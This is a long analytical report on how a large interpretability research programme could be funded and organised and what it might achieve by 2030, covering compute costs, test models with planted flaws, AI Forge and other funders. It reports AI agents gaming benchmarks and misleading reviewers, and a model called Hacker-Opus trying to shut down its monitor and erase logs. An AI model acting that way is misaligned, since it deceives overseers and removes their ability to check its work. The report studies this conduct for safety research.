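Training a single autoencoder on a small model takes little compute. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports using two processors to train 30 autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B in 17 hours and 30 on Gemma-2-9B in 60 hours, with 500 million tokens per autoencoder. Each autoencoder therefore took about 1.1 processor-hours on the 2B model and 4 on the 9B model.

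More text sharply increases the compute needed. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used 80 gigabytes of text, roughly 20 billion tokens, and needed 116 processor-hours for one layer of a 1.7B model. A 1.5B model took 352 hours with the same text and the same ratio of dictionary size to activation length. Published hours are therefore only a rough guide to what another team would need.

Google DeepMind estimated that training its 2024 set of autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Epoch estimates that training Gemma 2 9B took 4.3 × 10²³ operations, so the autoencoders took about 6.5 × 10²².

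For the hypothetical model, suppose a team trains one autoencoder per layer, each with a dictionary of a million items, on 10 billion tokens. The encoder and decoder each need a weight for every pair of activation entry and dictionary item, which comes to 2 × 16,384 × 10⁶, or about 33 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (3.3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{10} \approx 2 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations per layer}$$

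Training autoencoders for all 100 layers then takes 2 × 10²³ operations. The team also has to run the model to produce the activations. A standard transformer of this shape has about 320 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter per token, so running it adds 6.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is about three times the compute for a single autoencoder, but only 3% of the compute for all 100.

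If each processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100, the whole job takes around 140,000 processor-hours, or about $420,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The job needs only about 0.3% of the computation in Epoch's speculative estimate for training GPT-5.

The actual requirement would be higher, because this estimate covers a single successful attempt and leaves out storage. Published sets are also more thorough. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the Gemma 3 tools, describes autoencoders at three places in each layer, with several dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, and further versions for the chat models. If a similar set for GPT-5 again took 15% of the model's training compute, it would need about 10²⁵ operations. That is 50 times the estimate for the hypothetical model and more than Epoch's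 estimate for training Kimi K2.5. A programme would therefore have to choose which layers and dictionary sizes it needs.

Tools that follow a computation across layers need even more compute and parameters. A cross-layer transcoder learns how dictionary items at each layer contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one, so it needs weights for every such pair of layers. A model with 20 layers has 210 pairs and a model with 100 layers has 5,050, which is 24 times as many for five times the depth. McDougall and colleagues found a way to make the compute grow roughly in line with the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained these transcoders only on the 270M and 1B models. On the larger models, their multi-layer tools cover only four layers.

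### Labels and models with known flaws

A frontier company or a large public programme could afford this compute. Good test data is harder to buy. Wu and Wei could produce a million labels because changing a few words in a text reversed its label, but labels that need expert judgement are much more expensive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid AI safety researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. If an expert at that rate judges 12 transcripts an hour, 10,000 labels cost $125,000 and a million cost $12.5 million. Even experts can't supply the labels for a hidden goal.

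Models with planted flaws avoid this problem because their builders know the answer. A programme would need many of them to compare tools fairly. To estimate a tool's success rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the number of independent test models required is about

$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

If a tool succeeds half the time, estimating its success rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes 384 models. AuditBench has 56, which gives a margin of about 13 points. That figure is optimistic because the 56 models share 14 hidden behaviours. If models with the same behaviour are all equally easy or hard for the tool, the margin is closer to 26 points. The best tool on AuditBench's Llama models beat the next by 6 points. Testing both tools on the same models makes the comparison more precise, but detecting a difference that small would still take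 a larger collection.

Building several hundred models is feasible, since Shenoy and colleagues made 682 to train their introspection adapter. Making them realistic takes more work. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing families of models trained to lie held the beliefs they were meant to hide, so researchers have to check each kind of model before using it as a test.

The programme would also have to keep some tests secret from the people who build the tools. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this with AI agents that were trying to improve a model's behaviour. For each kind of bad behaviour, the agents could optimise scores on three to five benchmarks, but the operating system blocked their access to another. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements didn't generalise. Interpretability researchers are similarly tempted to adjust a tool until it finds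 the flaws in a familiar set of models.

A hidden test takes effort to build. Before accepting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. It also required a starting score between 0.05 and 0.9, so that the model was capable of the task but had room to improve. As models become more capable, the easy tests stop being informative and someone has to replace them.

### The workforce

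Reliable counts of full-time interpretability researchers are hard to find, and companies rarely publish the size of their teams. Author lists give only a rough sense of scale. The technical paper on Gemma Scope 2 has six authors, and the paper on NNsight and NDIF has 20. Some authors may have worked part time, and the engineers who kept the processors running may not be listed, so these counts should not be read as team sizes.

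Experience may be scarcer than headcount. Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited 28 people as experienced researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on a relevant problem. These recruits had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average. The sample isn't representative, and few researchers at the leading companies may have been available. Still, a programme that wanted hundreds of senior people would probably have to train many of them.

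### Automated researchers

AI agents could do part of the work. The best test of this so far is an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each problem. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

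The score measured how much of the possible improvement on each benchmark a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap they closed on several benchmarks. If those fractions are 0.5 and 0.08 on two benchmarks, the geometric mean is 0.2, while the ordinary average is 0.29. The geometric mean is zero if either benchmark fails to improve. This made it hard to score well by improving one benchmark and neglecting another.

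The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging evidence that methods found on small models can carry over to larger ones, although the range of sizes is modest. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some alignment training before the experiment.

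Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the conditions favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their submitted ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems that humans worked on, no human idea both preserved the model's other abilities and scored above zero.

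The check on other abilities was also weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Checking agents' work can cost far more than running them. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the processors for training. If a researcher at $150 an hour spent one hour on each of the 150 methods, the review would cost $22,500, about 23 times as much. A programme that uses agents heavily will therefore need ways to select which results people should review.

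A monitor and a follow-up review by Claude confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in ten it copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The team says its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warns that an agent more intent on a high score could manipulate the evaluations or tamper with the scoring.

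### Automating interpretability

The agents' task had a benchmark that could score each attempt, which most interpretability work lacks. Researchers have tried to create a similar score for explanations. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes a method that OpenAI introduced in 2023. One language model reads texts that activate a neuron, a single unit of a network, and writes a short explanation. Another reads only the explanation and predicts how active the neuron will be on other texts. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the explanation scores.

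A wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on capital cities and the explanation is "cities". If the test words are five capitals and five animals, predictions based on that explanation are right for all ten. If they are five capitals and five other cities, the predictions are right for only five. The score depends on the test words, much as a probe's score depends on its test set. It also doesn't measure whether the neuron affects the model's answers.

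One proposed improvement is to score an interpretability tool by how much it helps another agent predict a model's behaviour. The tasks would have answers that can be checked by brute force, though only with a lot of compute, such as which training examples would improve the model most. The agent that designs the tool would never see the final tasks. This would reward understanding that generalises, and a probe made for one property would do badly. But the score wouldn't cover a model's long-term intentions, because brute force can't establish what they are.

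Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, would have a human expert decide what counts as correct. This research agenda from the University of Oxford sets out eight questions for building a system that can explain a model's answer to a specialist, such as a doctor, in medical terms. When the specialist points out a mistake, an agent would find the parts of the model responsible, compare ways of editing them, and make a permanent change after checking for side effects. Barez would judge explanations by whether experts catch more errors, because an explanation fails if it persuades someone to trust a wrong answer.

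That is a good standard, but one of the agenda's examples shows how difficult it is to meet. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system explains that the model gave too little weight to the flight and favoured a worst-case diagnosis over jet lag, and it offers to steer the model's later answers. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which can be fatal. A doctor might notice this, but one who accepted the plausible explanation and steered the model could make it more likely to miss clots in later patients.

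The main risk in automating this work is fluent but wrong explanations, which are easy to produce and hard to recognise. It is obvious when an agent's code crashes or its method lowers a score, but a false account of what a model was thinking can read just as well as a true one, and other tools may then rely on it. Natural-language autoencoders already add false details to their descriptions. On AuditBench, agents often drew the wrong conclusion even from accurate evidence. Having another language model judge the explanations helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

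People therefore still have to choose the tests and check that each one measures the intended property. They also need to look for evidence that doesn't come from the tool, such as training examples that could have caused the behaviour. An intervention can also provide such evidence if people first use the explanation to predict how the model's behaviour will change. Permanent edits need the most careful review, because an edit based on a false explanation affects every later user.

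### The scarcest input

Lack of access is the immediate obstacle for an outside group that wants to study a frontier model, and more money for processors doesn't remove it. But the leading developers have full access to their models and far more compute than the autoencoder estimate requires, and they still can't measure how often their probes for hidden intentions are wrong. Both groups are most short of cases in which someone knows what a model was really doing and can prove it without the tool being tested. Agents can generate candidate cases for a few dollars an hour, so the supply of usable cases is limited by how many candidates skilled people can verify.

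## How a large programme could be organised

Every team that builds interpretability tools would benefit from more test cases with known answers, so each has a reason to let another pay for them. A large programme could pay instead, but its founders would also have to decide who chooses the research questions, who has access to frontier models, who owns the tools and who judges whether the tools work. The table shows the usual arrangement in five kinds of organisation. Its government row describes AI Forge, a US programme that began in June 2026.

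| Form | Sets the goals | Can read frontier models | Owns the tools | Checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | The company | Its own staff | The company | Mostly the company |
| Government programme | Agencies, after consulting companies | Teams that a company lets in | Universities, which share them under open licences | The council that also picks the projects |
| Philanthropic fund | The funder | Teams that a company lets in | Usually the grantees | Other researchers, sometimes in a contest |
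| Prize | The sponsor | Teams that a company lets in | Usually the entrants | The sponsor's judges |
| Dedicated institute | Its director and funders | Staff that a company lets in | The institute | Outsiders, if the founders arrange it |

### Teams inside AI companies

A team inside a company can examine the internals of the company's models without asking anyone's permission, and it can move quickly. Anthropic published its first study of misuse probes on Claude in 2025, and by January 2026 it had run a probe-based system on a month of real traffic.

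But the company also chooses which risks to study, sets the thresholds and decides what to publish. It loses money if a finding delays a product, and outsiders can't repeat the work. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the activations behind its estimates of how often Claude recognises a test.

Companies also hire people who might otherwise check their work. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes several economists and philosophers who left universities for AI companies in 2026. Median salaries for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Access to the models may be an even stronger attraction. The newsletter compares these moves to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police, where people's incentives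 can shift without anyone noticing. None of these people is an interpretability researcher, but a programme that wants independent experts will probably face the same competition.

### What AI Forge asks for

DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF). They worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge argues that companies have the large models and the compute, while universities do deep research and train future researchers. Some research needs both, so neither side can easily do it alone.

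In January 2026, the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The resulting report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets out 15 research challenges in three areas. Five of them concern AI control, which covers ways to keep a system within limits even if it can't be trusted, such as secure sandboxes and automatic intervention while an agent is running. Another five concern robustness against attackers, including people who plant harmful examples in training data. The remaining five are about interpretability:

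- *Causal methods.* Researchers should find out which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms behave under stress, so that operators can predict and audit the model's behaviour.
- *Failures after long interactions.* When a system fails only after many steps, investigators should be able to trace the cause without access to the model's internals.
- *Automation.* Software should explain models to different kinds of user, with continuous checks on the explanations. DARPA warns that automation alone could produce fluent accounts that don't match what the model did.
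- *Agents.* Operators should be able to trace an agent's goals, plans, use of tools and changes to its memory. When a monitor notices unusual behaviour, the tools should suggest causes that people can test.
- *Scientific discovery.* Evaluators need ways to judge research by AI systems that know more than human experts.

The challenge on causal methods addresses a central weakness of probes, which is that they can read information the model doesn't use. The challenges on long interactions and scientific discovery don't require activations, so a team could do excellent work on either without making probes more reliable. DARPA doesn't specify how accurate a tool has to be for any of the five challenges, so that decision is largely left to whoever judges the results.

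### Money, access and progress since June

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. DARPA expects to make several awards annually. It says nearly 130 universities responded to the request.

GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the selection process in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle, on a single challenge. A Governing Council decides which teams may pitch their projects and which of those get funding. A year later, the teams demonstrate their results to the same council, so it will be judging projects it chose itself.

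The first cycle had a limit of $1.5 million per project, including overheads but not compute. The announcement, the request for information and the website don't give a total budget. If DARPA makes six awards a year at that limit, it will spend $9 million a year across all three research areas, plus the cost of compute. At the rate assumed earlier, a team's whole $1.5 million would buy 120,000 expert labels. At this scale, AI Forge is closer to an ordinary grant programme than to a concentrated effort.

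The rules also limit who can take part. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, and national laboratories can't join. Each university can submit only one proposal per cycle, even if it has several strong interpretability groups. These restrictions make sense for national security research, but they shrink an already small pool of experienced people.

DARPA promises university teams access to "frontier-scale compute and models". In the first cycle, this access comes through cloud services, and applicants estimate how much compute or how many model credits they need. Such credits normally cover using a model but not reading its activations, so a team that wanted to test causal methods on Claude or Gemini would need a separate agreement with the developer.

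It isn't clear that any developer has offered one. In August 2026, the programme's website listed 13 government sponsors and 129 participating institutions, but no AI company. DARPA is relying on persuasion, telling companies that joining will improve their credibility in national security, give them influence over how people verify future AI systems, and let them draw on university talent. Those benefits give companies a reason to attend meetings and perhaps donate credits, but exposing a model's internals carries a bigger commercial risk, so they may want more in return.

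The August page also listed no active projects or published results. The first cycle has since closed, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives 23 October as the date for a new schedule. Projects run for a year, so none could have finished by then.

The organisers planned to revise the challenges every six months and have done so once. The new list has nine challenges in four areas. Interpretability now has two challenges, down from five: predicting failures as they emerge, and establishing what caused them. Automation and agents no longer have their own interpretability challenges, and the work on scientific results has moved to a new area called AI assurance.

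The narrower questions should be easier to test, because a team can check whether a tool gave a warning before a failure. Revising the challenges often also makes sense in a field that changes this quickly. But projects last twice as long as the interval between revisions, so a team could finish its work on a challenge that the organisers have already dropped. A one-year award is also long enough to build a set of test models, but too short to follow one tool through several generations of frontier models.

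### Other forms of public support

In its policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a wider range of funding. Besides the research agreements between agencies and companies, it asks Congress to fund interpretability through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. It also recommends that agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. It doesn't propose a sum.

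Several of these ideas depend on better measurement. The government can't promise to buy a lie detector unless it can specify what the detector must do, and it can't favour interpretable systems unless it can rank systems by interpretability. The memo says this ranking is currently difficult and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, could develop standard metrics. That work should come before any purchasing preference, because agencies might otherwise reward the company with the most convincing explanations, whether or not they are correct.

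Public funders also can't match the companies' spending on compute. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* quotes Ellen Zegura, a senior official at the agency, who expects it to be "priced out" of the most powerful systems. She wants researchers to have access to systems one level down, close enough to the most powerful that promising ideas can still be carried over to large systems. The evidence on probes gives this strategy some support, since methods for building probes that work on small models have mostly worked on larger ones. Researchers still couldn't use these systems to study deception that arises only in the most capable models.

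A law could give outsiders access that funding alone can't. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year and require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors. If the auditors could read activations, they could rerun a company's probes and look for errors the company missed. But the newsletter reported that House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and that Republican leaders were sceptical, so a programme shouldn't depend on the bill passing.

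### Contests and prizes

Philanthropic funders can choose questions that neither companies nor the military would pay to answer. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes funding for researchers at universities and nonprofits, with a focus on deception, including sycophancy and knowingly harmful advice from models. The funder plans a blinded contest between red teams and blue teams on detecting deceptive reasoning or communication. The blue teams must find deceptive behaviours they don't know about in advance.

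In this design, the blue team doesn't know in advance what to look for, unlike the researchers in some of the most impressive demonstrations. When Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to look for a model's planted aim, for example, they already knew which words to count. A contest also gives some researchers a reason to build difficult cases, which otherwise get less attention than new tools. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar game on hidden abilities, in which existing tools gave disappointing results that are useful to anyone deciding what to fund.

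A prize moves more of the financial risk to entrants, who do much of the work before they know whether they will be paid. Martian, an interpretability company, has offered $1 million for progress on four weaknesses of current methods: they often fail to generalise, have few practical uses, explain only narrow cases, and don't scale to frontier models. Entrants should compare their methods with simple alternatives such as linear probes and prompting, and the company considers a method successful only if it outperforms them. It also invites studies of how well findings on toy models predict the behaviour of larger ones.

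The prize focuses on models that write computer code. Researchers can run a program and inspect each step, so they can often check an explanation of what the model did without relying on the interpretability tool. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because running a program can reveal a hidden flaw but can't show whether the model put it there on purpose.

The sum is also small, as one million dollars is less than AI Forge's limit for a single project in its first cycle. And the prize sets no fixed standard for winning, such as a required score on a secret set of models. Martian plans to award grants and prizes according to how much progress each paper could make on the four problems, so the judges must estimate a paper's promise, much as they would for an ordinary grant. A prize for meeting a fixed standard would depend less on their judgement, but someone would first have to build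 the secret test.

### A dedicated institute

An institute with stable funding could employ engineers and expert reviewers for years, keep a collection of test models secret, and negotiate access with a developer once on behalf of many researchers. Short grants and prizes support this work poorly. The UK's AI Security Institute already does some of it, with its game on hidden abilities and its models trained to lie.

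A useful precedent is the Allen Institute for Brain Science, a nonprofit that made a widely used atlas of where genes are active in the mouse brain. Tim Requarth points out in *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* (Nautilus) that the atlas required many scientists and technicians but no new theory. A collection of several hundred models with verified flaws would be similar. Individual researchers would get little credit for building one, but every team could use it.

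The founders would need to separate the people who build the institute's tools from those who test them. Otherwise the institute would be evaluating its own work, as the companies do now. A developer might also withdraw access to its models after an embarrassing result, so any agreement should let the institute publish its findings and guarantee access for a fixed period, whatever the findings are.

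### Is interpretability more like the genome or the brain?

The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project both concentrated money and people on a single goal, but their results were very different. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots*, both started without the technology they needed, and many researchers criticised both.

The genome project aimed to determine the order of about three billion pairs of chemical letters in human DNA, so anyone could measure its progress by counting the pairs finished. When the project formally began in 1990, existing methods were too slow and expensive, so its leaders first invested in better sequencing technology. Two US government agencies ran it under a joint agreement, and one of them, the National Institutes of Health, funded several centres with five-year grants. The first director resigned in 1992, and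 a successor took over nearly a year later with a revised plan. The project still kept its momentum, which the Federation credits to clear goals and the number of institutions that shared responsibility for the work.

The Human Brain Project set out to simulate an entire human brain. It ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without achieving this, although it contributed to neuroscience. In 2014, nearly 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter that questioned the project's science. One objection, as Nautilus reported, was that nobody knew how much detail to include. A simulation could represent molecules, cells or whole networks of cells, and the right choice depends on a theory of how the brain works, which neuroscientists didn't have. By 1986 they had mapped every connection in the nervous system of a roundworm, which has only 302 neurons, but decades later they still had no complete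 model of how the worm works.

Interpretability researchers have far better data than neuroscientists. They can read every weight and activation of an open model, run it again on the same text, and change any part of it to see what happens. But like neuroscientists, they lack an agreed theory. Researchers describe models in terms of neurons, directions, dictionary items and circuits, and Martian notes that the field has no consensus on what counts as a mechanism or a feature. A programme that promised a complete explanation of a frontier model by a fixed date would resemble the brain project, because collecting more activations and building larger dictionaries wouldn't show which description was correct.

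Missing technology was a smaller problem for the genome project because researchers could check a new sequencing machine against a slower method they already trusted. Researchers can similarly check misuse probes against expert review of the conversation, but probes for hidden intentions have no equivalent check.

Interpretability as a whole is therefore closer to the brain project, but some of its work is more like sequencing a genome. Examples include training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a large open model, repeating Wu and Wei's measurements on larger model families, and building 400 test models with many different hidden behaviours. These are the tasks to concentrate in one place, because the programme's leaders could publish a numerical target for each and outsiders could tell whether they had met it.

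### The case for many independent groups

Letting one group choose the approach is risky while a field lacks an established theory. Edvard Moser, a Nobel Prize-winning neuroscientist who signed the open letter, told Nautilus that neuroscience was too young for all its funding to go to a project with a single aim. Requarth recommends relatively small grants to varied laboratories and notes that a few young researchers worked out the structure of DNA without a large project.

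Recent work on interpretability supports this view. A central programme set up in 2024 could easily have spent most of its money on sparse autoencoders, then a popular method, a year before Google DeepMind's team gave them a lower priority. Independent groups have also caught problems with important results, such as the threshold that Cooney and colleagues corrected and the wording cue that Al Zami and colleagues found in a set of lies. Researchers who depended on the same director for funding might have been slower to look for them.

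Small groups have serious disadvantages too. They test their tools on different models and datasets, which makes the results hard to compare, and few could afford to build hundreds of test models. Most also can't negotiate with a frontier developer. Dividing a programme's whole budget into small grants would not solve these problems.

Suppose that ten groups each try a different approach, and each approach independently has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

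$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A single approach would need a 65% chance of success to do as well. However, this calculation assumes that people can recognise the approach that works. Suppose the available test passes 90% of tools that work and 20% of tools that don't. On average, 0.9 working tools and 1.8 useless ones will pass, so only a third of the tools that pass will work.

If the programme funds ten more groups, the chance that at least one approach works rises to 88%, but still only a third of the tools that pass the test will work. If it instead spends the money on a better test that passes only 2% of useless tools, that share rises to 83%. This favours a mixed structure, in which one institute builds the tests, keeps them secret and arranges access to frontier models, while many independent groups develop the tools. The institute's funders should also pay some of those groups to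 look for faults in the tests, because an undetected fault would mislead every group.

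## What such a programme could achieve by 2030

By the end of 2030, a large programme could probably make probes a routine part of releasing a frontier model. It might also produce tools that find a known share of a model's hidden flaws, with outsiders confirming that share. It is unlikely to explain nearly everything that a frontier model computes. These judgements are inferences from how current tools perform, and there is too little evidence to attach probabilities to them.

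The best-known published forecast is by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced systems. That prediction covers 2030 to 2035, so it could come true after the programme ends.

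| Result | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | Anthropic's goal, as Amodei stated it in 2025 |
| An "MRI for AI" works on very advanced models | 2030 to 2035 | Forecast by Amodei in 2025 |
| Developers plan and check probes for every new frontier model | End of 2030 | Inference from the size laws and from misuse probes in use |
| Outsiders measure what share of hidden flaws a tool finds in a frontier model | End of 2030, if work on the tests starts early | Inference from auditing games and new offers of access |
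| Researchers have a near-complete account of a frontier model | After 2030, if ever | Inference from how little current tools cover |

### Probes as routine engineering

Engineers can usually estimate how a part will perform before they build it, then measure whether they were right. Researchers can do some of this with probes. Wu and Wei can often predict probe error on the next larger open model, and Google and Anthropic already use probes to watch for misuse of commercial models. But the sizes of those commercial models are secret, so only the companies can test the size laws on them.

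To show that probes had become routine, a developer would predict a probe's error before training it on a new model, both for inputs similar to its training data and for inputs unlike it, then publish the predictions and results. On open models, the size law's predictions were within 25% of the true error 72% of the time, compared with 49% for assuming no change, which gives a reasonable standard to match. A fixed margin of 0.02 would be too easy to meet on a frontier model, because a prediction of 0.05 would pass even if the true error were 0.03.

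A developer that releases four models a year and predicts the error of six probes on each would make 96 predictions from 2027 through 2030. If 72% of them succeeded, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to show that the law beats the simple assumption. The real margin would be wider because predictions for the same model tend to be right or wrong together, so several companies should take part.

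Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes a good case for putting simple tools first. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, a "really boring" technique that works. He wants a portfolio of different checks, each adding some confidence that a system is safe. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and designing new ones only when these fail.

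The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which have checkable results and stand in for a safety goal nobody can measure directly. A tool that produces interesting pictures but no better results would fail such a test early. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

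*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reasonably objects that finding the direction for a concept reveals very little about how a model works, for example how it would answer a difficult question in veterinary medicine, and at best gives researchers "a primitive lie detector", whose accuracy depends on the probe behind it. That dependence hardly matters for misuse, where a company can measure what its probe misses, but it matters for deception that nobody requested or planted. Routine engineering by 2030 would therefore probably cover misuse and the kinds of lies researchers already know how to produce, but it wouldn't show how often a probe misses other lies.

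### Finding unknown flaws at a known rate

In 2025 Amodei described a checkup that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would use it to find a problem, try to fix it, and check again to see whether the fix worked, much as a doctor uses a scanner. His evidence included an early auditing game.

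Researchers have since added natural-language autoencoders and introspection adapters, but the results don't include a detection rate for a frontier model. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside Anthropic's models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). On this evidence, Anthropic will probably miss its 2027 goal unless the tools improve very quickly.

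Amodei hasn't given up on the aim. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities and argued that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he named interpretability as one of four areas that would benefit from the time, along with alignment, testing, and the quality of day-to-day operations. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that he now compares interpretability to an fMRI scan, which shows brain activity.

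A detection rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real model has. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution might help. Suppose one team examines a frontier model with an interpretability tool and confirms $n_A = 12$ flaws. Another team tests only the model's behaviour and confirms $n_B = 10$, and $m = 6$ flaws are on both lists. The tool found 6 of the 10 flaws that the behavioural team found, or 60%. If the two methods find flaws independently, the tool's 12 flaws are also about 60% of the total:

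$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. In practice, both teams would tend to find the same obvious flaws, which makes this estimate too low. A flaw hidden from both methods would not be included in the estimate. The programme would therefore also need to secretly plant flaws that are hard to find.

Success by the end of 2030 would mean that an outside group had run such an audit on at least one frontier model. The group would also have published the share of planted flaws found and the number of false reports, and compared both with the results of investigators who had no access to the model's internals. The tool should also have found some real flaws that behavioural tests had missed, confirmed by independent evidence such as the training data. If a tool finds 60% of planted flaws, an audit would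 need about 92 separately designed flaws to show with 95% confidence that the tool finds more than half, whereas AuditBench has 14.

Outsiders may soon have a better chance of doing this work. In his September plan, Amodei commits Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Infobae reports that they would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and proposed requiring them by law.

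If this access covers activations, it would remove a large obstacle to testing interpretability tools on frontier models. But the evaluators' main job is to check the company's safety practices and help assess its models, so testing the tools would probably take extra people, and a programme could pay for them.

More realistic test models are also starting to appear. Ball describes Hacker-Opus, a model Anthropic trained in 80 reinforcement learning environments known to reward cheating. When it couldn't solve a hard proof honestly, it tried to shut down the program monitoring it and erase the log. It tried to get around its restrictions in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the version it was trained from. This misbehaviour developed through reinforcement learning, as it might in a real case, so the model may carry fewer of the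 obvious traces that narrow finetuning leaves. But this is only one model, and a fair test would need many like it.

### Can any tool rule out deception?

Even a tool with a good detection rate can't show that a model is honest. Suppose that before an audit, people think there is a 10% chance that a model deceives its developer. The tool detects 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. (All three numbers are invented.) If the tool finds nothing, the remaining chance of deception is:

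$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.047$$

The audit has roughly halved the risk. With a detection rate of 95%, the remaining chance that the model is deceptive would be 0.6%. But this calculation depends on the detection rate for the kind of deception the model would actually engage in, and researchers can measure detection rates only on test models. If a deceptive model hid well enough to set off the tool only 10% of the time, as often as an honest one, a clean result would leave the chance unchanged at 10%. Critics can therefore accept any success rate on test models and still doubt that the tool would catch the deception they fear most.

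Nanda shares much of this doubt. A forum post, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as saying he doesn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees that some people want". He thinks partial tools are useful anyway. If people can be fairly confident that an early system isn't sabotaging them, they may be able to trust the next generation more, though he told 80,000 Hours that he isn't sure this works.

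In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) of Stanford University defends interpretability against six kinds of sceptic. He concedes the most on safety, where he concluded in August 2025 that he had no success story to point to. He discusses the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people noticed from the model's behaviour and fixed by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped.

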